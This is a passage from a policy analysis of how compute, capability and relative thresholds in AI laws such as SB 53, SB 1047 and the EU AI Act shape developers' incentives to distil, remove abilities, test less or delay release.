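**Compute triggers.** A developer can avoid a compute trigger by training a smaller model, but that model will usually be less capable. The loss is much smaller if the developer can distil an existing larger model, as Model B's developer did. Once a model is over the threshold, making it less dangerous does not reduce the developer's duties. Model A's developer would have the same duties under SB 53 even if it had removed all knowledge of viruses from the model.

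**Capability triggers** can reward developers for removing a dangerous ability. The Chinese company Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026. According to The Next Web, this cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. Moonshot did this to limit misuse, not to avoid a legal trigger, but a law with a threshold of 85% would have given other companies a reason to do the same. A threshold of 80% would not have rewarded a reduction of that size. Even after the reduction, the model was far better at the test than its predecessor, which scored 33%.

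The reward should depend on whether the ability is really gone. The think tank CNAS (2023) notes that people can often modify an expensive model with a few hundred dollars of extra training, and can easily train away its refusals. Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights in November, so anyone could try to teach it the missing material. Executive Order 14110 counted abilities that someone could easily restore, which is a sensible rule here.

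A capability trigger can also reward developers for testing less. Model B's developer could pay for a careful comparison with the leading models, but this would most likely produce evidence that the company has expensive duties under the AI Act. If it doesn't run the comparison, the model is still legally in the class, but the Commission will find this much harder to prove. The developer could also run a weak test and report the result honestly.

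Early versions of SB 1047 avoided this problem for covered models by exempting developers from the duties only if they first ruled out hazardous capabilities. Other laws could take the same approach by requiring a specified test and treating a missing result as a failure, but they would first have to define which developers must run the test.

**Relative triggers.** Defining models by comparison with the best ones gives developers a reason to delay release. If Model A's developer waited another month, the model would be 13 months behind and outside both relative definitions, though just as dangerous. The delay would do little harm in this case, but it would be worse if companies kept using such models internally while they waited.

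### A presumption that officials can correct

The AI Act's compute presumption seems better than a compute threshold alone. Developers usually know whether the presumption applies to their model, and the Commission can still correct it in either direction based on what the model can do.

The process works better for removing models from the class than for adding them. Model A's developer has a strong incentive to request an exemption and collect the evidence, although DLA Piper notes that it can be difficult to show that unexpected abilities won't emerge. Model B's developer has little reason to draw attention to itself, so designation depends on the Commission noticing the model.

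When officials add a model, the designation should not apply retroactively, and the developer should get some time to comply. Legal certainty would be easier to satisfy if the Act had a transition period, like the six months that gatekeepers get under the Digital Markets Act. Six months without safeguards could be dangerous for a model that can design viruses or break into networks, so it would make sense to require security measures immediately and allow more time for paperwork and audits.

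Legislators could also add a lower threshold that required only a short test. Suppose it was 10²⁴ operations for general-purpose models and 10²³ for those trained mainly on biological sequences. All three developers would then know before training that they had to test their models. The test would have to be cheap, because many small companies can afford 10²⁴ operations and would have to run it. Model B's developer still couldn't be sure of the result in advance, but it could budget for the test and wait for the result before promising customers a release date.
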